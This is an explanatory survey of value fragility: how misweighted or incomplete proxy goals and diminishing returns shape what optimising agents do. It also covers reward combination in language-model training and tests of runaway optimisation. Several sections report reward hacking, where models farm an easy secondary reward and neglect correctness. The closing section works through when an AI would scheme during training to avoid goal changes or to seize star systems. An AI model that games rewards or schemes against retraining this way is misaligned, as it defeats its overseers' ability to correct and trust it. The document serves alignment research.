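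Neth supports Minimal Balance by imagining the goods as parties bargaining over limited resources. It would be surprising if the best agreement left every absent party with nothing. For Actual Balance, his example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. It might gain by making each paper a little less significant, but if its papers had no significance, no number of them would make its research as successful as it is now.

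The department example works well because significance seems close to essential for good research. If an omitted good is essential and the starting state has positive value, Actual Balance must hold, because any state without that good is worth nothing. If the values of the goods simply add up, whether Actual Balance holds depends on the particular values involved.

Actual Balance is also stricter than it needs to be when the proxy omits several goods. In the website example, the agent does harm by lowering the total from 16 to 14.1. But a state with no wellbeing and equal amounts of the other three goods would total 17.3, so wellbeing doesn't satisfy the condition, and neither does diversity. It would be enough to require that every state with *all* the omitted goods at their floors is worse than the start.

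### Worse than the start, and by how much?

For goods that add up, Actual Balance is least plausible when the maximiser gains far more resources than anyone has today. Suppose the website starts with the same total of 16, but the limit on the sum of squares rises from 100 to 10,000. The agent ends with about 70.7 units each of revenue and engagement quality. Its final total of 141 is only 71% of the best possible, but almost nine times the starting total. By the same reasoning, an AI that spread through the galaxy could waste much of what was possible and still improve on the present.

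A ceiling on the value of each good changes this result. If value is the sum of x/(x + 1) over the four goods, a world with 5 units of each is worth 3.33. A future that lacks one of them is worth less than 3, however many resources it has. So if each good has diminishing returns and its value approaches a ceiling, Actual Balance can hold even when the future is enormously rich and none of the goods is essential.

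Whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe also depends on the baseline. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define catastrophe relative to what an agent would achieve if it knew nothing about the world or its designer's values. For an untrained robot, that baseline would probably be falling over and lying there. They also consider it unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid.

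Neth measures the harm in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the best possible value minus the value of the agent's final state. Actual proxy loss is the starting value minus the value of the final state. In his example, the ideal loss is 2.40 from any starting point, while the actual loss is 1.75 when the agent starts at (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, when it starts at (2, 2). Discovering and maximising the true value function is worth doing if it uses up less value than the ideal loss.

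Measuring these losses requires a cardinal scale, which the two balance conditions don't provide. The next table shows the starting and final values of the world that starts at (3, 3), each as a share of the best value. A world with neither good counts as zero.

| Value function | Starting state (3, 3) | Final state, without beauty |
|---|---|---|
| (x + y) / (x + y + 1) | 99% | 93% |
| x + y | 90% | 64% |
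| (x + y)^10 | 36% | 1% |

All three functions rank outcomes in the same order and satisfy both of Neth's conditions. The conditions imply that the agent makes the world worse, but the loss can range from a few per cent of the best value to almost all of it. Someone who accepted the last function would trade the final state for a gamble with a 2% chance of the best state and a 98% chance of a world with neither happiness nor beauty.

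## Wrong weights and diminishing returns in the maximiser's own goals

An agent that leaves a good out of its goals may reduce that good to its minimum. It seems much safer for the agent to value every good but give some the wrong weight. How much safer depends on the shape of the agent's own value function as well as its weights.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), of Dovetail Research, study agents of this kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, true value is U(a₁, …, aₙ), where a₁ to aₙ are the amounts of n attributes, such as happiness, and U is continuous and rises with each of them. A *tradeoff proxy* is any other continuous function V(a₁, …, aₙ) that also rises with each attribute. More of any attribute is better under both functions, so their rankings of outcomes can differ only over how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

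A possible state is on the efficient frontier if nobody could increase one attribute without reducing another. Suppose that the attributes can't grow without limit. Then for any value η below the best possible, Cross and colleagues prove that

some tradeoff proxy leads to a true value of η or less ⇔ some state on the frontier has a true value of η or less.

Here, a proxy "leads to" an outcome if the world approaches that outcome as optimising power grows without limit, whatever the starting point or method of optimising. The worst tradeoff proxy therefore leads to the least valuable point on the frontier.

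The first half of the proof shows that an agent whose proxy rises with every attribute never does worse than the least valuable frontier point. It can't settle below the frontier, because there it could still get more of one attribute without giving up any of the others. The second half shows that such an agent can end up at any point on the frontier, depending on its proxy. Any possible state with more of one attribute than a given frontier point has less of another, so some increasing function has a contour line that touches the set of possible states only at that point. An agent that maximises this function ends up there.

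Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant on a fixed budget. It cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it can measure both accurately. Better ingredients mean fewer meals, so the frontier runs from a few excellent meals to many awful ones. Because the frontier includes the point where the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely, some function that rises with both attributes is highest there.

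How bad the far end is depends on whether the goods are essential. Suppose ten goods share a fixed budget and value is the sum of their square roots. The least valuable frontier point puts the whole budget into one good, and it still has 32% of the best value. If value is the geometric mean of the ten goods, the same point is worth nothing. (Cross and colleagues assume that value always rises with every attribute, which isn't true of an essential good's partners when that good is missing, but their proof of the theorem uses only the continuity of U.)

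### What counts as a slight difference

The definition of a tradeoff proxy doesn't limit how far V may differ from U. For example, V could assign one extra meal the same value as a million satisfied customers. So although the theorem shows that caring about all the right things is not enough to rule out a bad result, it doesn't show that slightly wrong weights are dangerous.

Cross and colleagues also stress that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over proxies. An obvious choice would favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to write it down, and the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes.

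In another of their results, closeness means how often two functions agree. They imagine an agent that controls two railway switches. People give the four possible settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent gives the first three settings the same values but gives the crash a value of 1. It agrees with people on three of the four settings and still chooses the crash. When amounts are continuous, a proxy can match people's values as closely as one likes over any share of the possible states short of all of them, and still have a thin spike at the worst state. Cross and colleagues admit that this construction is not very natural.

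A guarantee that covered every state would be much more useful. If the proxy never differs from true value by more than α, the agent's choice is worth at most 2α less than the best state, because the proxy can underrate the best state by at most α and overrate the chosen state by at most α. But testing an agent on a sample of states can't establish this guarantee, because the proxy's error may spike at a state outside the sample.

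### One unit split between two goods

Suppose an agent has one unit of resources to split between x and y, and the evaluator judges the result by √(xy). The best split is half each, with a value of 0.5.

An agent that maximises 0.51x + 0.49y spends everything on x, because each unit of resources adds 0.51 to its score if spent on x and 0.49 if spent on y, however much x it already has. This leaves no y, so the result is worth nothing by the evaluator's standards.

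An agent that maximises 0.51√x + 0.49√y behaves very differently. It stops moving resources to x when a little more x would add no more to its score than a little more y, which is when

0.51/√x = 0.49/√y.

So x/y = (0.51/0.49)², or about 1.08, and the agent spends 52% on x and 48% on y. The evaluator gets 99.9% of the best value.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same condition gives x/y = 81. The agent spends almost 99% on x, and 22% of the maximum value remains. With weights of 1 and 0, it spends everything on x and no value remains. Diminishing returns in the agent's goals almost remove the harm from a small misweighting and reduce the harm from a large one, but they don't reduce the harm from omitting a good entirely.

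More generally, suppose the agent maximises (axʳ + byʳ)/r, with r below 1 and not zero. Dividing by r ensures that the function rises with both goods even if r is negative. The agent then chooses

x/y = (a/b)^(1/(1 − r)).

The exponent magnifies or shrinks the error in the weights. It is 2 for square roots, 10 for r = 0.9, and grows without limit as r approaches 1. At r = −1 it is 1/2. Logarithms correspond to r = 0, where the agent splits its resources in proportion to its weights.

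| What the agent adds up, with weights | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| x^0.9 and y^0.9 | 98% | 26% | 0.003% | 0% |
| √x and √y | 99.9% | 92% | 22% | 0% |
| log x and log y | 99.98% | 98% | 60% | 0% |

The figures are shares of the best value, as judged by √(xy). An evaluator who judges by √x + √y would lose much less, because neither good is essential to them. They would get 71% of the best value if everything were spent on x, and 78% from the square-root agent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

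The linear agent does badly because it treats two complements as perfect substitutes, not because its weights are slightly wrong. Even with weights of exactly 0.5 and 0.5, it would be indifferent between all the possible splits, including the two worst. If the evaluator also added up the goods, with weights of 0.49 and 0.51, an agent with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would still spend everything on the wrong good, but the evaluator would lose only 4% of the best value.

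The outcome also depends on which states are possible. Cross and colleagues consider people who value 2a + b and an agent that maximises a + 2b. If a + b can't exceed 1, the agent puts everything into b, and people get half of what they could have had. If instead a² + b² can't exceed 1, the frontier bulges outwards, so the agent still chooses some a, and people get 80% of what they could have had. Like the rising costs in the website example, a bulging frontier has much the same effect as diminishing returns.

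### Where the curve has to go

Diminishing returns in the agent's goals must apply to each good separately. Applying them to the total, as in √(0.51x + 0.49y), leaves the ranking of splits unchanged, so the agent still spends everything on x.

Giving each good a separate curve may not be enough if the curves aren't steep near zero. Take an agent that maximises 0.9 · x/(x + 1) + 0.1 · y/(y + 1). The first bit of y raises its score at a rate of only 0.1 per unit, and x raises it faster until there are two units of x. With two units of resources or fewer, the agent produces no y. With ten units it splits them eight and two, which keeps 80% of the best value, and with a thousand it keeps 87%. This agent would seem to care nothing for y in a test with few resources, but would produce plenty of it if it had many. The square-root curve avoids this problem because its slope is unlimited at zero,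 so the agent always produces at least a little of each good.

A different remedy is to optimise less. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilisers, which pick at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the options instead of taking the best. If every split of the unit is equally likely at the start, a quantiliser that has the linear goal 0.51x + 0.49y and picks from the top tenth spends 90% to 100% of the unit on x. On average this keeps 41% of the best value, while a maximiser keeps none. If it picks from the top hundredth, it keeps 13%. But a completely random split keeps 79% on average, so pursuing this goal even weakly does harm, though less than maximising it.

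### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Weights can also represent doubt about what matters. If an agent thinks there is a 51% chance that only x matters and a 49% chance that only y does, its expected value is 0.51 times the value of x plus 0.49 times the value of y, so it acts exactly like an agent that values both with those weights.

A 2019 thought experiment uses this to explain why people fear single-minded optimisers. A robot can move along a row of three squares. It is 50.1% sure that the correct goal is to spend time in the leftmost square and 49.9% sure that it is to spend time in the rightmost. If each turn in the correct square is worth 1, no matter how many came before, the robot should go left and stay there for ever.

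Someone who cared only about the right square might have agreed in advance to this apparent failure, because before knowing which goal the robot would find more likely, they would have had an even chance of getting every turn. If the robot walked back and forth instead, it would waste turns in the middle square. When goals are linear and compete for the same resources, it can be sensible to pursue only the more likely one.

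The argument changes if returns diminish. Suppose a turn in a square is worth 1/(1 + log n) when the robot has already spent n turns there. Value then grows almost linearly, but the robot will keep returning to both squares for ever, whatever nonzero probabilities it gives the two goals. We may therefore fear single-minded optimisation partly because we know that our own values have diminishing returns and suspect that the agent's do not.

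That explains the fear well but gives only weak assurance about what the robot will do. With natural logarithms and a 90% chance that the left square is the correct one, another turn on the left remains better than a first turn on the right for about 3,000 turns. With a 99% chance, it remains better for more than 10⁴² turns. Given unlimited time, the robot would visit the right square infinitely often, but the universe may end before its first visit. If value rises more steeply, so that n turns in a square are worth √n in total, the robot with the 99% chance would spend about one turn in 9,800 on the right.

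The agent also needs to know how quickly returns diminish, and doubt about this does not average out. Suppose an agent has a million units to split between x and y. It is sure that y is worth √y, and 90% sure that x is worth √x, but it gives a 10% chance to x being worth x. It maximises

0.1x + 0.9√x + √y

and spends only about 25 of its million units on y. The small chance that returns to x don't diminish determines nearly everything it does, because a straight line far outgrows a square root. If the evaluator's value function is √x + √y, this keeps 71% of the best value, and if it is √(xy), it keeps 1%.

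The right goal also has to be among those the agent considers possible, and the agent must not give it an unfairly low probability just because it is complicated. The candidate goals need comparable scales, or the agent will favour whichever goal is easiest to score highly on, even if that goal is unlikely to be the right one.

All this matters less if a compromise is available. Suppose the robot could also reach a square worth 0.7 per turn on the left-hand goal and 0.5 on the right-hand one. Even with linear goals, it would choose that square, because it would expect 0.60 per turn there and only 0.501 in the left square.

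### Adding up rewards in language models

Developers face the same choice of shape when they train a language model for several qualities at once. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, developers have often used a weighted sum of their scores.

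Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed an early alternative. They call an answer good in some respect if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. If r is the answer's score and r₀ the reference answer's, the reward model puts the probability of this at σ(r − r₀), where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Instead of adding the scores, they add

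log σ(r₁ − r₁₀) + log σ(r₂ − r₂₀).

Each term rises almost linearly while the answer is well below the reference, and levels off above it. If judgements about the two qualities are independent for any given answer, the sum is the log probability that the answer is good in both respects. Maximising the sum therefore aims for answers that are both helpful and harmless.

Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two qualities, and another does so with probability 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. Their raw scores add up to the same total, so training on that sum favours neither. The first answer has a 0.81 chance of beating the reference on both qualities, while the second has a 0.45 chance. At a standard setting, training on the transformed sum multiplies the balanced answer's probability relative to the other's by about 1.8.

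This is the logarithm problem again. A sum of logarithms has diminishing returns and no complementarity, but it ranks answers in the same order as a product. Here the product also describes the model's behaviour, because this kind of training multiplies each answer's earlier probability by an exponential of its reward, and the exponential undoes the logarithm.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model on public data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the ordinary sum. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the untrained model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often, and its answers had more balanced scores. When training had changed the model only slightly, the advantage seemed to come mainly from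 requiring both qualities. The ordinary sum did much worse after larger changes because the model had learned to exploit errors in the scores. In tests on one quality at a time, for example, models trained on raw scores overused lists and advice to consult a professional.

The results depended on where the curve levelled off. When Wang and colleagues set this point using the same reference score for every question, helpfulness was worse than with no curve. A score that is excellent for one question may be mediocre for another, so a fixed reference score can make the model stop improving too early.

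### When one reward is easier to earn

More recent work finds that adding up rewards can fail even when developers choose the weights carefully. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training models to use tools, describes a reward with five parts. Correctness had a weight of 1, and the other four parts rewarded good working habits, such as grounding answers in evidence and avoiding redundant steps. The model could earn points for grounding whether or not its answer was right. Looking like a good agent is often easier than being right, so the model could gain more by collecting the easy points and neglecting correctness.

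*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports the same pattern across several models, tasks and ways of combining rewards. The models learned to earn an easier secondary reward almost every time, while their success at the main task collapsed. The paper also proves that this happens under any rule that treats the rewards symmetrically and gives credit when the model succeeds on only one of them, if the secondary reward is sufficiently easier to earn. Training moves towards the secondary reward even if the model starts out favouring the main one.

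Diminishing returns are little help when each reward is either 0 or 1, because taking the square root changes neither value. The proof doesn't cover multiplying the two rewards, because the product is 0 unless the model earns both. But a model that seldom earns both at once would then get very little feedback to learn from.

Another option is to change the weights during training. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that raises the weight on rewards that are lagging, unstable or stagnant and lowers it on those that the model has nearly maximised. The method gave more balanced rewards than fixed weights or other changing weights, and better performance on reasoning, writing with citations and open-ended tasks. Diminishing returns on each reward have a similar effect, because they make improvements to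 a lagging reward worth more.

The choice of shape also matters in chemistry. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, uses the geometric mean or a smoothed minimum instead of the ordinary average, because maximising the average tends to raise one property while sacrificing another. The choice matters most when a compromise gives up much of both properties, so that the frontier bends inwards. For example, if x and y must satisfy √x + √y = 1, the middle of the frontier has only 0.25 of each. Maximising the plain sum therefore leads to either end, where the total is 1 rather than 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.25 in the middle and zero at the ends.

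### Asking language models to balance two objectives

These experiments change the rewards used in training. One can also give a trained model a task, explain that its returns diminish, and see whether the model acts accordingly. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models this way in *BioBlue*, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten runs of 100 steps for each task.

In one task, the model could harvest up to ten units at each step and divide them between two objectives. The model was told that the more it had collected for an objective, the less its next harvest for that objective would earn. It also saw its totals and rewards. Splitting the harvest evenly would have earned the most, so the reward had no flaw for the model to exploit.

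Both models often started well and then put everything into one objective. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its harvest fairly evenly for a few steps, but from step 11 it gave all ten units to the first objective at each step, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. An even split would have given 615 each.

The lopsided run keeps 91% of the best value if value is the sum of the square roots of the totals, but only 66% if value is √(xy). Both totals were above 100 at the start, so even complete neglect left a fair amount of the second objective.

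Pihlakas and Kuriakose then added a hint that balancing the totals is beneficial. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that the hint improved performance notably but did not prevent every failure. With the hint, one run of GPT-4o mini still ended with totals of 125 and 1,105. In a better run, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended with 659 and 571.

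Another task had objectives that were worth satisfying only up to a point. The model had to keep two measures close to a target of 100 while random changes pushed them up and down. It could raise either measure by consuming resources, and overshooting the target was as bad as falling short. Both models mostly succeeded with one measure, but with two they sometimes kept raising one far past its target. By the end of one run, GPT-4o mini was consuming over 300 units of one resource at most steps, and the corresponding measure was nearly 11,000 above its target. The other measure stayed within a few units of its target.

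These results show that telling a model about diminishing returns doesn't guarantee it will act accordingly. They are weaker evidence about how often models fail, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose read the logs by hand and published examples of failures without overall rates. Both models also date from 2024.

The cause is also unclear. The models may have been copying their own recent actions, since they tended to keep making a choice once they had repeated it a few times. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest another possible cause, that training on weighted sums of rewards could have taught the models to treat objectives as perfect substitutes, but they didn't test this. They plan a further task in which the two objectives are complements, like left and right shoes, so that neglecting one would do much more harm.

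### Judging a later self

An agent's goals may change, and it may then have to judge what a later version of itself would do. Carlsmith considers this in a 2023 report on scheming, which is when an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. If training changes the AI's goals, it will use any power it gains for the new goals instead of its present ones. The present AI is then the evaluator, and its later self is the maximiser.

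The calculations for people and machines apply here unchanged. Suppose the AI now values two goods equally, and its later self will maximise 0.9√x + 0.1√y. If the AI's present value function is √x + √y, it can expect 78% of the best value from its later self. With √(xy), it can expect 22%. If training removes one of two essential goods from its goals, it can expect no value. An AI with fragile values therefore has less reason to scheme, unless it can also prevent its goals from changing.

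Carlsmith also points out that an agent may get 99% of its utility from few resources. Suppose an AI's utility from R star systems is R/(R + 1), so that 99 of them provide 99% of the maximum. If its later self controls 10²² star systems and devotes only one in 10²⁰ to what the AI now values, that is still 100 star systems, and the present AI would consider the result nearly perfect. An AI with linear utility would consider the same future almost worthless compared with what was possible.

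Such satiable goals make changes in goals easier to accept, which removes one reason not to scheme. But they also make an AI easier to satisfy without scheming. Suppose people credibly offer it one star system for good behaviour, while a successful scheme would lead to the 100 star systems and a failed one to nothing. The satiable AI values the offer at 0.5 and success at 0.99, so it should accept unless scheming has more than about a 50% chance of success. The linear AI should scheme if the chance is above 1%. If people offer nothing, the satiable AI gives up nothing by scheming, so even a small chance of success makes scheming worthwhile.

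An AI that already has 99% of its possible utility may still want more resources. The last 1% is worth taking if doing so is safe, and extra resources may help protect what it has. If it holds 99 star systems that are only 90% secure, and taking everything would make them 99% secure, it has a strong reason to take everything.

How the AI uses the remaining resources depends on what else it values. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 to its own satiable goal and a weight of one in a million to each star system that people use as they like. After it has taken about 999 star systems for itself, another would add less than a millionth to its utility, so it would leave the rest to people. If it gives no weight to people's use of resources, it has no such reason to stop, because taking another star system would still add slightly to its utility, while giving it to people would add nothing.
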